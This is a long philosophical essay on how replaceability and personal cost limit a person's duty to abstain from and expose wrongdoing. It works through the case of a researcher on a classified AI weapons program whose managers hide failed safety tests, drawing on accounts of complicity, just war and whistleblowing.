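Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin tie complicity more closely to causation. Lepora (2017) describes it as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. The word "potentially" leaves room for people whose help turned out not to be needed. Contributions also come in degrees, depending on how proximate, reversible or frequent they are. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives a formula for blame:

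*CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)*

*CB* is the contributor's blameworthiness. *RF* is her responsibility, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew. *BF* is the badness of the main wrong, *CF* is the size of her contribution, and *SP* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

Mara does not want anyone to die, so *SP* is zero, but she still bears some blame under the first half of the formula. *CF* is lower because she is one of hundreds, and lower still because she is replaceable, since it depends partly on how essential her contribution is. It also depends on features such as proximity, which the availability of a substitute does not affect. But *CF* is multiplied by *BF*, so a small part in a catastrophe can be as blameworthy as a large part in a lesser wrong. With invented numbers, a contribution of 0.01 to a wrong of badness 1,000 gives the same result as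 a contribution of 1 to a wrong of badness 10.

However, the formula cannot supply a cost ceiling. When robbers coerce a bank teller, she is complicit, but *RF* is zero and so is her blame. Most people would say a teller with a gun at her head may hand over the money. A man who kills a stranger under the same threat may also escape blame, but many would say he still acted wrongly. The formula can assign zero blame to both, even though the teller's act is permitted and the killer's is only excused.

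### Harms with more contributors than they need

Barry and Øverland do connect replaceability to cost. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five of the loads would have killed her, so each of the ten can truthfully say that she would have died anyway. Barry thinks that people would rightly scoff at this excuse. He and Øverland call such harms overdetermined. In their view, someone who knows that the harm will happen regardless has a weaker responsibility not to contribute, but one that is still significantly stronger than a bystander's responsibility to prevent it. In terms of ceilings:

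*R*(needed contribution) > *R*(unneeded contribution) > *R*(allowing).

Their reason is that an unneeded contributor does not, on her own, give rise to harm. If Susan, one of the ten, had never come to the river, Sally would still be dead. So Sally lacks one strong complaint against Susan, though Susan still belongs to the group that killed her. The table lists Barry and Øverland's verdicts on several versions of the story and on the case of Tom, who shovels waste into a lake and helps to drown a man.

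| Contributor | Would the victim die anyway? | What is lost if she or he refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan | Yes | The convenience of not driving to the town dump | She must refuse |
| Susan | Yes | Her job | Unclear; if she contributes, she owes compensation |
| Susan | Yes | The lives of two other innocent people | She may contribute |
| Susan | No | The lives of two other innocent people | She must refuse |
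| Tom | Yes | His own life | He may contribute |

The two versions with other innocent lives at stake differ only in whether Susan's waste is needed to kill Sally, and that changes the verdict. Barry adds that if it took all of a hundred loads to kill Sally, Susan would still not be allowed to add hers to save the two others. Her load is a small contribution even then, so the ceiling is lower when a contribution is unneeded, not when it is merely small. It is not lowered for a junior engineer if nobody else can do her minor task, but it is somewhat lower for a leading scientist with an equally able deputy.

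Tom's case shows how far the ceiling can fall. A person may not kill someone who would otherwise live, even to save himself, but Tom may save himself by adding a load that makes no difference. Susan's case is harder to judge. Barry doubts that saving her job would permit her to contribute, then allows that it might, but insists that she would owe Sally something even if her contribution were justified. The verdict on Susan matters most to Mara and is the least certain in the table.

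Barry's other example, the rich country that sells arms to a dictatorship, can test the excuse if we suppose that a second country would sell the same weapons the next day. Refusing to sell would then leave the population no safer, and on Barry and Øverland's view the first country's responsibility would weaken. But it would still have supplied the means of terror, and the cost of refusing, lost export revenue, looks more like the trip to the town dump than like Tom's life. The second country can also use the same excuse, and if both accept it, the regime gets its weapons because each seller expected the other to behave badly.

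### When nobody knows whose contribution counts

Susan knows that her waste makes no difference, but a researcher seldom knows this about her work. Polkamp (2019), in *Individual contributions to collective harm*, compares two ways of dealing with this uncertainty. One, Kagan's, is to ask how likely a person is to make a difference. Suppose a shop orders 25 more chickens after every 25th purchase. For most totals, one buyer staying away would save no chickens. But if exactly 25 people buy, any one of them could have prevented the order and saved 25 chickens by staying away. If every total is equally likely, staying away has a one in 25 chance of saving 25 chickens, so it saves one chicken on average.

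Resignations may work the same way. A program might absorb four but have to postpone deployment after a fifth. Mara doesn't know how many of her colleagues are thinking of leaving, so she cannot assume that her own departure would be futile. Kagan concedes that this reasoning fails for people who know the total. If 67 people are certain to buy chickens, the shop will order 50 more even if one of them stays at home, so none of them has this kind of reason not to buy.

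Barry and Øverland's test covers many of those cases too, because it depends on how likely a person is to be part of the group that actually causes the harm. In Tom's original story, he and fifty neighbors each shovel a load of garden waste into a lake, and Robinson drowns when the water covers his island, which takes only forty loads. If they arrive one at a time, the first forty kill Robinson and the other eleven contribute nothing, but if they all shovel at once, all 51 contribute. Tom's reason to refrain is that he might be among those who contribute. Its strength depends on how probable that is and how bad the outcome would be, and he must weigh it against the cost of refraining and any benefit to other people.

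Polkamp objects that personal cost will outweigh this reason too easily. When someone is unlikely to be in the group, ordinary benefits may be enough to outweigh it. Even someone who is certainly in the group may contribute almost nothing. Mary, for example, drives a gas-guzzling car around the desert for fun, and if her emissions affect anyone, they may make countless people imperceptibly thirstier during a drought. Polkamp also questions whether being part of the group is wrong at all, since a group can act wrongly without every member doing so.

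Barry replies with an argument about compensation. Suppose ten people harm Sally when seven would have been enough. The presence of three extra people cannot cancel her claim to compensation, so all ten must be liable to pay a share. If none of them had done anything wrong, it is hard to see how others could make them pay without violating their rights. The same reasoning applies to force, since someone could impose more harm on any of the ten to save Sally than on an innocent bystander.

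This is a good reply to the suggestion that contributors do nothing wrong, but it is weaker against the complaint about cost because it leaves open how large a loss would make contributing permissible. The reason to refrain may still be too weak to bind someone who faces a serious loss. But the complaint fits Mary much better than Mara. Mara knows that her work is in the system, so she will almost certainly be in the group that causes the harm. She is also one of a few hundred contributors to many deaths, rather than one of billions of contributors to a slight change in the weather.

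### Whether abstaining is usually easy

A high limit on the sacrifice a duty can require is easier to accept if people seldom have to sacrifice nearly that much. Bennett's explanation of why killing seems worse than letting die also relied on harm being easy to avoid. Lichtenberg's examples of harmful shopping and travel, which she calls the New Harms, challenge both ideas. She suggests that, judged by results, giving aid may even matter more than avoiding harm. Giving a hundred dollars to an aid organization is probably more certain to help someone than cutting a hundred dollars' worth of carbon emissions is to prevent harm. Similarly, Mara's report might do more for the people at risk than her resignation.

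Lichtenberg also examines the thought that personal cost limits only positive duties. Most people agree that losing $10,000 lessens Emma's responsibility to aid the homeless. Nobody thinks that James may kill his uncle because he will lose $10,000 if he doesn't. But Lichtenberg suspects that murder is a misleading example. The law treats duress as mitigating even in violent crime, and in accident cases it counts the cost of being careful directly. Under a test named after the American judge Learned Hand, someone who failed to take a precaution is liable only if

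*B < P × L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the gravity of that harm. She concludes that if costs to the agent count, they should count for negative and positive duties alike.

This conclusion is compatible with the asymmetry. Cost can count for both duties but have a different limit for each, so $10,000 may be more than Emma is required to bear and less than James is. Lichtenberg accepts that someone who has helped to cause suffering has an extra reason to relieve it, though she thinks this doesn't settle how much that reason adds. She also says it is a mistake to infer that negative duties are less strict because they are hard to keep. Her argument therefore gives us reason not to assume that abstaining demands little, but it doesn't show that the limit on what abstaining can demand is low.

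Hand's test would require a lot of Mara. A one per cent chance of killing a thousand people is ten expected deaths, and few people would say a career outweighs that. Lichtenberg notes that the test does not exactly fit the New Harms, because each person causes a fraction of the harm instead of risking all of it.

She also proposes making such duties less demanding through collective action. When a city bans plastic bags, for example, shoppers no longer have to find out which bags are harmful or change their habits alone. A rule that let all the researchers in a laboratory decline certain projects would reduce the sacrifice each of them has to make. It might also make them harder to replace, since the colleague who would have taken over could decline as well.

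### Staying to restrain the program

Williams's best-known example illustrates the case for staying. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and badly needs a job. A laboratory offers him one researching chemical and biological warfare, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone else will accept, and in Williams's original version that person is likely to pursue the research more zealously. George could therefore slow the work by taking the job. Mara can make the same argument. If she stays, she can press for more tests and object to the launch, whereas her successor may not care.

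Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, accept this kind of reasoning under a strict condition. They hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. The argument does not depend on Mara's own losses, so it does not change her cost ceiling. It is similar to Susan's reason for adding her waste to the river, which is to save two other people.

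Williams answered that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does, and that George would betray his integrity by taking the job. Lichtenberg agrees that responsibility is not just a matter of results, but sees no reason why integrity should concern only the harms a person does and not those she fails to prevent. If Lichtenberg is right, George could cite integrity as a reason either to take the job or to refuse it. A stronger objection is that the condition is hard to meet. Staying is not the only way to restrain the program if reporting the tests would stop the launch. And if Mara keeps improving the system in the hope of later influence, the program gets her labor now, but she may never get the influence.

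Her replaceability also weakens the argument. If the program can easily replace her, her work adds little harm, but her managers have little reason to listen to her. If the program needs her, they may listen, but Susan could not justify a needed contribution even by saving two lives. The argument is strongest for someone whose technical work is easy to replace but who has unusual authority, such as a seat on a panel that can block deployment.

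Every researcher in the program can also argue for staying to restrain it, on the grounds that a replacement would be more zealous. If two hundred researchers stay for that reason, the program keeps a full staff and never has to recruit the zealous replacements they feared. Each of them also keeps a salary, which is a reason to be suspicious of the conclusion that they should stay.

Barry's idea of a secondary responsibility helps to describe people who stay anyway. A secondary responsibility is what someone ought to do given that he will not do what he should. A man determined to fight in an unjust war ought at least to avoid killing civilians, but this does not make it right for him to fight. Similarly, a researcher who will not leave ought to restrain the program as far as she can, whether or not she was right to stay.

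Government staff may give a more institutional reason for staying. McMahan (2006), in *On the Moral Equality of Combatants*, considers the argument that an army serves its morally important purposes best if soldiers obey orders rather than act on their own judgment of each war. Soldiers may have no time to reflect, and the information they need may be secret. Both are often true in a classified AI program. But this division of labor works only if somebody higher up makes an informed decision. Mara's managers are hiding the tests, so if the officials who approve deployment have not seen them, her obedience protects a decision that no informed person has made.

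### Soldiers who refuse an unjust war

Soldiers are the closest worked-out comparison for someone who would suffer greatly for abstaining. The philosopher Michael Walzer defends the traditional view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill as long as they obey the rules of war, even if their own side's cause is unjust. McMahan rejects this view for two reasons. First, people who defend themselves against aggression keep their right not to be attacked, so soldiers who fight for an unjust cause kill innocent people even when they aim only at enemy troops. Second, their attacks advance the unjust cause, which has other victims. The second reason extends naturally to people who support the fighting without taking part in it, and their position is much like Mara's.

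McMahan then argues that threats can at most excuse fighting, not justify it, and that they excuse it roughly in proportion to their severity. If someone will kill you unless you fight a stranger to the death, the threat no more entitles you to kill the stranger than a failing organ would entitle you to take his. McMahan holds elsewhere that most soldiers in unjust wars act impermissibly, but that most have excuses that reduce or sometimes remove their culpability. He thus requires people to bear extremely high costs rather than do wrong, but judges many of those who fail to do so quite leniently.

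McMahan makes an exception for two Roman gladiators whose captors would execute both for refusing to fight. If they fight, one survives. Morality could not coherently require each man to let the other kill him, so each may try to win. McMahan thinks wars are almost never like this. Armies seldom execute most of those who refuse, and a war affects many people besides the soldiers. Mara's case also differs from the gladiators', because the people her system would kill are not fighting her.

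Soldiers sometimes suffer less for refusing than they expect. Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, a review of McMahan's *Killing in War*, holds that a soldier can have a duty to disobey even if the penalties are harsh. But it also reports S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 to 20 per cent of combatants in the Second World War fired their weapons. Not everyone accepts these figures, though the review says it is undisputed that many soldiers in battle did not fight. If so, soldiers could often avoid killing at less risk to themselves than if they had openly refused. A researcher may likewise be able to transfer quietly when a public refusal would ruin her.

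Governments can also choose to make refusal less of a sacrifice. McMahan (2013), in *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, argues that soldiers should have the option of selective conscientious objection, refusing to fight in a particular war without rejecting all war. He would keep some penalties for practical reasons. Kimberley Brownlee replies that the state should protect soldiers who refuse an unjust war, not penalize them. Soldiers tend to be loyal and to believe in their wars, so they are unlikely to refuse, even in small numbers, unless the war is unjust. It is still hard to test whether a refuser is sincere. A similar right for AI researchers would reduce what they have to give up by abstaining, without changing the most that morality could require them to give up.

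The comparison is limited because the person a soldier shoots would usually have lived if the soldier had held his fire, and McMahan's stranger would live if you refused to fight him. Both are needed contributions, so McMahan's verdict does not conflict with permitting Tom to add a superfluous load to save his own life. The verdict applies most directly to an operator who aims an AI system at people and to a researcher whom the program could not replace.

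Suppose, though, that Mara were certain that a colleague would do the same work as quickly and as well. A threat to her life would then probably release her from the duty to abstain. The loss of her job probably would not, because Barry doubts that it would be enough to release her even if only one life were at stake, and far more are at stake here. Prison for refusing lies somewhere between the two, and these arguments do not settle whether it would release her. Most civilian researchers do not face prison for refusing, and few can be certain that a replacement would do equally well.

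## Exposing wrongdoing as a duty of rescue

A willing replacement may weaken Mara's duty to stop working on the system but does not excuse her silence about the tests. Her replacement would do her technical work and might never see the results. If Mara is the only person outside the cover-up who has read them, nobody else can report them. Her position is close to a rescuer's, since other people have created a danger and she can warn of it. The standard account of when employees must go public similarly treats whistleblowing as a means of preventing harm to others.

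### De George's five conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a rule of thumb for engineers and other staff of large corporations who believe a product is unsafe. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes the original wording. An employee is *permitted* to go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns; and
3. they have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

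She is *obliged* to go public if, in addition:

4. she has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

This wording does not mention what the employee stands to lose, but a later version does include personal risk. A course page from TU Delft, a Dutch university, attributes that version to De George. It requires the employee to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety, so a threat to her can reduce the number she must try. Under the fifth condition, she is obliged to disclose only if she has good reason to believe that doing so will probably prevent the harm "at reasonable cost (all things considered)". An unreasonable cost therefore removes the obligation but leaves the permission. The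 phrase does not distinguish her own losses from other people's.

The fifth condition also covers the chance of success, and its versions differ on how high that chance must be. De George's original wording requires strong evidence that going public will work. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page about an employee of the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, requires only a reasonable chance. The difference is large when many lives are at stake. Suppose Mara had a one in ten chance of preventing a thousand deaths. She would save a hundred people on average, yet she would not have strong evidence that publicity would work. It would be odd if she could stay silent in that case but had to speak when she was nearly certain of saving one person. It is better to lower the cost ceiling gradually as the chance of success falls, until nothing is required when the chance is zero.

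Some summaries of De George's five conditions treat requirements for obligation as requirements for permission. *Corporate whistleblowing* (Novakovic, 2023) lists documented evidence among the conditions for permission, and *When Should You Blow the Whistle* (Ethics Sage) lists all five. A poorly supported disclosure would then be wrong, whereas De George thought it optional. This stricter reading is hard to accept in the case of an engineer with honest doubts about a car. It is more plausible for state secrets, because a disclosure that endangers other people needs a fair prospect of doing some good.

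The fourth condition creates a special difficulty in a classified program. Mara has read the results, but taking copies home would probably be a crime. TU Delft's version of the condition requires only that she have access to the evidence, so she could tell an oversight office which files to open without removing them. A journalist could not open those files, so to go public she would have to copy them or ask people to take her word.

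### Davis's three paradoxes

The philosopher Michael Davis argued that this standard theory conflicts with what is known about whistleblowers. Kline (2006) defends De George in *On complicity theory*, tracing all three of Davis's objections to misunderstandings of the theory or misreadings of its model cases, such as the Challenger disaster and the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank. Kline's explanation is more convincing for some of the objections than for others.

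The *paradox of burden* concerns personal sacrifice. Davis takes the theory to rest on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so with little sacrifice. Whistleblowers usually put their careers at risk, so such a duty would bind hardly any of them. Davis seems to misunderstand the theory here, because nothing in De George's five conditions limits the duty to disclosures that demand little of the whistleblower. A duty of rescue can also demand more than Davis assumes. Woollard's rescuer must accept broken legs, and BMJ's *Rescuing the Duty to Rescue* (2014) uses physicians' duties to warn to question whether the duty of easy rescue covers only rescues that require very little sacrifice. A defender of De George can add that when the sacrifice is too great, the whistleblower has done more than she had to. But this doesn't explain why many whistleblowers believe they were doing their duty.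 Some of them may be wrong, but it would be surprising if nearly all of them were.

The *paradox of missing harm* is that some admired whistleblowers had no harm left to prevent. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. He had opposed the launch of Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. His testimony to the presidential commission investigating the disaster came too late to save them. One answer is that honest testimony could still protect other crews, who were going to fly on shuttles with the same boosters. Another is that De George said employees may go public if his conditions hold, but did not say they may do so only then. His theory can therefore allow a disclosure that only corrects the record, though it can't explain why anyone would be obliged to make it. Mara's case does not raise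 this problem, since the government has not yet deployed the system.

The *paradox of failure* is that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about. If so, few of them have strong evidence that they will succeed, and De George's fifth condition almost never holds. A defender of his theory can reply that a general record of failure does not determine the odds in a particular case. An employee with clear documents who writes to an official able to cancel the launch has better prospects than one who takes a suspicion to a newspaper. But this reply concedes that employees in the second position, who are common, are not obliged to speak under De George's theory.

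The objections about burden and failure suggest that a duty to go public binds less often than admirers of whistleblowers suppose. It could still be a duty of rescue, since a swimmer is seldom obliged to enter a stormy sea to save someone. Davis preferred to derive the duty from the employee's own part in the wrong. Kline objects that this cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers even when disclosure may damage a company's reputation, eliminate jobs and lower its share value. That support makes sense if whistleblowing is meant to prevent harm.

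### What rescue laws require

Several European countries punish people who fail to help in an emergency, but limit the duty when helping would be dangerous. Section 323c of the German Criminal Code applies to accidents, common dangers and emergencies. It requires help that is necessary and that one can reasonably expect of the person, in particular where he can give it "without substantial danger" to himself and "without breaching other important duties". The maximum penalty is a year in prison. Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code applies to anyone who could, "without risk to himself or to third parties", prevent certain crimes by acting immediately or assist someone in peril. The basic penalty is up to five years in prison and a fine of 75,000 euros.

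The French wording excuses people who face any risk, while the German wording excuses them only if the danger is substantial. Both require much less sacrifice than Woollard, who thinks a rescuer must accept broken legs. The German code also excuses people whose other duties conflict with helping, and the French code excuses those whose help would endanger third parties. A researcher who kept a state secret might appeal to those grounds even if nobody had threatened her. The two provisions also fit her case poorly because they are designed for emergencies that call for immediate help, and a deployment may be months away.

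Common law, the legal tradition of England and most of the United States, generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. An adult who watches someone else's child drown in shallow water usually commits no crime. Parents, people who created the danger and those who have taken on responsibility for the victim are among the exceptions. A few American states have also passed rescue statutes, including Vermont, where the fine is at most 100 dollars.

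One exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, which may include warning them. The therapist has promised confidentiality and did not cause the danger, much like an employee who comes across a cover-up. But the court relied on the therapist's professional relationship with the patient, so the decision does not create a duty for everyone who learns of a threat.

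The absence of a legal duty does not show that there is no moral one. Most people think the adult at the pool did something wrong, even though lawmakers can have practical reasons not to punish him. In *Risky rescues and the duty to blow the whistle*, Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu (2010) similarly hold that a positive duty for employees to blow the whistle may be defensible, but that writing it into law is not feasible.

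### Whether the limit on rescue ignores the victims

Mara might say that a morality that requires her to go to prison for strangers asks too much of her. Sobel, in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, uses a kidney case to show how such complaints ignore the victims' losses. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of his. Consequentialism, the view that people must bring about the best overall outcome, requires Joe to give her one, which critics call too demanding. But the critics' own morality lets Joe keep both kidneys and leaves Sally to die, so if one simply compares the losses, their view is more demanding on her than consequentialism is on him.

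The critics can answer that morality requires Joe's loss but only permits Sally's. But this contrast is close to the distinction between causing and allowing harm, which the complaint was supposed to support.

Samuel Scheffler proposed limiting moral demands without such a distinction by letting each person give her own interests extra weight. Kagan objected that this would permit too much. Suppose Mara may count her own losses a hundred times over, and that this justifies letting people die to protect her career. The same multiplier would also justify killing them to protect it. Blocking the second conclusion requires a separate ban on doing harm, so the size of her loss alone cannot explain the asymmetry between her duties.

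Liam Murphy also rejects the complaint about demandingness, but he thinks that only the costs a moral theory requires should count as its demands, not the losses that result when it permits people not to help. Sobel replies with an invented theory that matches ordinary morality except that anyone may do anything to Joe and nobody has to help him. This theory requires no one to hurt Joe, but he could fairly protest that it is very hard on him. Counting costs over a whole lifetime does not help the critics either, because poverty and illness can burden people who receive no aid as constantly as giving would burden those who could help.

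The best reply is to accept Sobel's point and stop using the size of the sacrifice as independent evidence. York (2024), in *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness*, separates two complaints that are often confused. A *cost-based* objection says that a sacrifice exceeds some fixed amount that morality may never demand. A *reasons-based* objection says that the sacrifice is too large for the reasons offered in its favor. For example, it would be too much to ask someone to die so that everyone in the world could have a free latte, even if the total gain in happiness were enormous.

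York rejects the cost-based version using the example of a village whose residents take turns keeping watch. If attackers come, the guard must blow a horn, even though the sound will draw them towards her and she may well die. She has this duty because she agreed to it and everyone is relying on her. So no single amount of personal loss releases everybody from every duty.

A defender of the asymmetry can therefore make a reasons-based argument. Sally's death is a powerful reason for Joe to help her, and it counts in full, but it doesn't settle the matter because Joe has authority over his own body, including his kidney. Quinn and Woollard argue for that authority without first assuming that a helper's losses matter more than a victim's. Sobel can accept this form of reasoning, since he denies only that complaints about demandingness can establish that the distinction between required and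 permitted losses matters.

Given this reply, Mara cannot defend her position just by pointing to the ten-year sentence. She must claim that even a thousand people's need gives them no right to ten years of her life, which is much less obvious than the same claim about one person.

The guard's case also shows that voluntary commitments can raise the limit on how much a person must sacrifice. Sobel notes that people who make many promises cannot complain that morality is too demanding when it requires them to keep their word. He adds that a theorist must not invent such commitments, for instance by claiming that anyone who takes up philosophy agrees to give away most of her income. A safety officer whose job is to raise the alarm is much like the guard. It is less clear that a researcher hired to improve the system made such a commitment.

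### Duties that oppose disclosure

Even if Mara is willing to accept the personal consequences of speaking, she may have other duties that weigh against it. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) examines several of these duties as they apply to people who obtain and disclose classified information without authorization in broadly democratic states.

The first is a promise. Staff with security clearances often swear to keep secrets, and Delmas accepts that they ordinarily have a moral duty of confidentiality. She denies that this duty always prevails, because the force of a promise depends partly on its content. A gangster who has promised to say nothing about a murder, for example, is not morally bound to stay silent. Delmas also doubts that the duty is what Raz called exclusionary, meaning that it forbids the employee even to weigh opposing reasons. She cites Brownlee's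 argument that the formal rules of an office can never cover every situation and so sometimes conflict with the responsibilities that justify the office. If secrecy rules exist to keep the public safe, managers who use them to hide failed safety tests create such a conflict.

Novakovic suggests that someone who rightly breaks a promise of confidentiality may still owe an apology or some other form of compensation, and calls what is left to put right "moral residue."

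Harm to security is a more serious objection. Disclosure can expose undercover agents or endanger troops, and Delmas thinks governments have a real interest in some secrets. But she argues that officials often exaggerate the danger. The United States long refused to let detainees at Guantánamo Bay see the evidence against them, supposedly for security reasons, and by her account no danger followed when their trials began to meet minimal standards of due process. She answers that whistleblowers should edit what they release. Editing works for most evidence of misconduct, such as a casualty count or a failed test. It works less well if the evidence itself shows how to build a dangerous system, since nobody can take back a design once a hostile government has copied it.

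Delmas thinks leaking state secrets is wrong in general because it is a kind of vigilantism, which she calls "political vigilantism". She doesn't think broken promises, disloyalty or harm can provide that general explanation. Citizens of a democracy decide collectively, through elections and laws, who may determine what stays secret. A person who leaks classified material crosses that boundary on her own authority to challenge how the state uses or distributes power. Delmas distinguishes this from treason, which aims to weaken the institutions a state needs to protect itself. On this account, even a harmless leak by someone who never promised secrecy is wrong unless something justifies it.

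Delmas thinks leaking can nevertheless be justified under three conditions. The state must be concealing serious wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should generally have tried lawful means first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless. She must also take serious precautions to limit the harm, by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully. Delmas contrasts Edward Snowden, who gave documents about American surveillance to journalists who edited them, with Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks more than 750,000 documents. She thinks Manning's failure to sort the diplomatic cables weakened the justification for the disclosure but did not necessarily defeat it.

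None of the three conditions refers to the whistleblower's own losses, because they concern whether she *may* disclose. Delmas also denies that she must accept punishment to prove her sincerity, and thinks anonymous leaks can be justified because the penalties are so heavy. If Mara could disclose safely without giving her name, she could not appeal to the cost ceiling by citing the losses she would suffer from disclosing openly. But anonymity may protect her very little in a small team where only a few people have opened the test file.

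### A civic duty to report crime

In separate work, Delmas asks whether citizens have a moral duty to report crime and corruption. The familiar argument for such a duty is that the state provides security and the rule of law, and citizens ought to help sustain these benefits. Since the police cannot enforce the law without information, citizens ought to report the crimes they know about.

Delmas thinks this duty to inform the authorities is real but narrower than governments claim. It does not cover harmless conduct that a state has criminalized, such as homosexuality. It also lapses when the authorities lack the power or the will to hold wrongdoers to account. During segregation, for example, officials in the American South systematically failed to prosecute white people for crimes against Black people. If the authorities are unreliable and the wrongdoing is the government's own, she holds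 that citizens have a duty to inform the public instead, even when doing so is illegal and risky.

This changes what counts as success. A report to the authorities fails if they do nothing, but Delmas argues that informing the public is worthwhile even if the wrong continues, because citizens who know about it can make better collective decisions. Her position conflicts with De George's fifth condition. Mara might be obliged to publish the results even with little hope of stopping the deployment, simply because voters have a right to know what their government is doing.

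This reason probably could not justify as large a sacrifice as saving lives could. Delmas observes that civic duties such as military service can demand a great deal, but she accepts that personal cost can override the duty to report and that ordinary citizens need not risk their lives to inform on criminals. She does not say whether a long prison sentence is too much to ask. Mara has a stronger case for staying silent to avoid prison if she can expect only to inform the public than if she can expect to stop the launch.

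Delmas treats legal protection for informants as a sign that the authorities can be trusted. A government that doesn't protect informants therefore weakens their duty to report to it, both because they stand to lose more by reporting and because they have reason to doubt that it will act. The lack of protection also strengthens the case for going to the public, but informants may lose even more by doing so.

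### Why Mara may owe a report but not publication

The duty to expose wrongdoing covers some acts that are much harder than others. A poor swimmer need not jump into a rough sea to save someone, but he must still shout for a lifeguard. The French statute likewise lets a person fulfil the duty to assist by summoning help. Mara should consider what she would lose by each possible disclosure and how likely it is to work. If the most effective disclosure would require too great a loss, she still has a duty to make one by which she would lose less, provided it has a fair chance of working.

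Suppose a researcher could report wrongdoing confidentially to the program's oversight office or publish it. To use invented numbers, the report would have a one in twenty chance of preventing a thousand deaths, and she would miss a promotion. Publishing would have a one in five chance of preventing them, and she would go to prison for ten years. If the duty can require her to give up her career but nothing more, she need not publish, even though publishing is more likely to prevent the deaths. She must still make the report, which would save fifty people on average.

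Her report also avoids most of the objections to disclosure. A secrecy agreement does not forbid her to tell an office legally allowed to receive the information, so she breaks no promise. The officials have clearances, so the risk to security is small. She uses a channel the state has provided, so she does not overrule the public's decision about who controls state secrets. Publication must be justified on each of these points before the question of her own sacrifice arises. Boot argues in *Obligatory Whistleblowing* that an obligation to remedy government wrongdoing can make disclosure a duty, but that a person may fulfil this obligation by blowing the whistle only if the disclosure meets the conditions that justify whistleblowing. He also argues that agencies ought to let staff dissent internally, meaningfully and without consequences.

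Many agencies do not, so reporting internally can still harm the person who reports. Thomas Drake of the National Security Agency raised his concerns about domestic surveillance through official channels, later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper, and then faced charges under the Espionage Act. A report can also make matters worse. If Mara complains to the managers who are hiding the results, they may delete the file or bring the launch forward. She would do better to go straight to the oversight office. De George's requirement to tell immediate superiors first looks like bad advice when those superiors run the cover-up.

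She also cannot satisfy the duty by emailing a supervisor who is certain to ignore her, which carries no risk for her and protects nobody. If the oversight office would listen and she can bear the consequences of reporting to it, she still has a duty to do so. If the office does nothing with her report, she must consider the next channel, perhaps a legislator authorized to receive secrets. Once publication is the only option left, the threat of prison may release her from the duty to expose the tests, though she may still be permitted to publish them under Delmas's conditions.

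## Whether insiders owe more than bystanders

If Mara is only a rescuer, the threat of prison may permit her to stay silent when publication is the last way to stop the deployment. But the rescuers in the standard examples are passers-by, and Mara works for the program. Suppose three people have seen the failed tests and would all go to prison for publishing them. A cleaner from an outside firm found a printout, a safety officer received the results because his job is to record them, and Mara came across them while improving the system. Most people would expect more of the officer and Mara than of the cleaner. What they know can't explain the difference, since all three know the same thing. But the officer's post exists to catch failed tests, and Mara helped build the system that failed them.

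### Reporting as part of the job

*Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) contrasts two ways of justifying whistleblowing. On the "Extrema Ratio" (last resort) view, it is an extraordinary act by an individual who follows her conscience and accuses her organization. Delmas's account of leaking as political vigilantism is an example of this view. On the "Deontic" view, whistleblowing is an ordinary duty of an organization's members, which helps the organization answer for its conduct and correct itself. Ceva and Bocchiola think a full assessment needs both views.

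Jing (2024), in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, sets out the reasoning behind the Deontic view. Each role in an organization works only if the others do. The officials who approve Mara's system, for example, depend on what the testers tell them. Wrongdoing in one role therefore threatens the whole organization, and a member who reports it helps repair a failure. An internal investigator who reports corruption is doing their job. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, describe such reporting as part of an ethics of office, and they would entrust oversight of an institution primarily to its members.

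The safety officer's job clearly gives him a duty that the cleaner lacks, but whether he must also bear greater losses to fulfill it is a separate question. Some jobs do require people to bear more. Firefighters, for example, must enter burning buildings that bystanders may stay out of. Michael Hardimon's definition of a role obligation, quoted in *A Philosophical Inquiry into the Fundamental Legitimacy of Civil Servant Disobedience* (Molewijk, 2025), helps to explain why. A role obligation is a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, and the role's function determines what it requires. A firefighter's function is to rescue people from fires, which nobody could do while avoiding all danger. Recruits know this when they join, and the public leaves such rescues to them.

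Reporting a failed test is different because the danger comes from an employer who punishes the report, not from the reporting itself. In an organization that works as it should under the Deontic view, the necessary cost *N* is low, so a member can have a duty to report even if the required cost *R* is also low. The view therefore explains why reporting should be routine better than it explains why anyone should have to accept ruin to report.

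Still, the officer can't drop his duty as soon as his managers become hostile. Managers often dislike bad news, and a safety officer who reported failures only when they welcomed them would be useless. Other people also rely on him, as York's villagers rely on their guard, and may not check the tests themselves. So his post plausibly requires him to risk losing it. It is much harder to argue that he accepted a risk of ten years in prison, since no ordinary description of his job includes that. Mara was hired to do research. Belonging to the program gives her a reason to report what she finds, but a weaker reason than the officer's to sacrifice her career.

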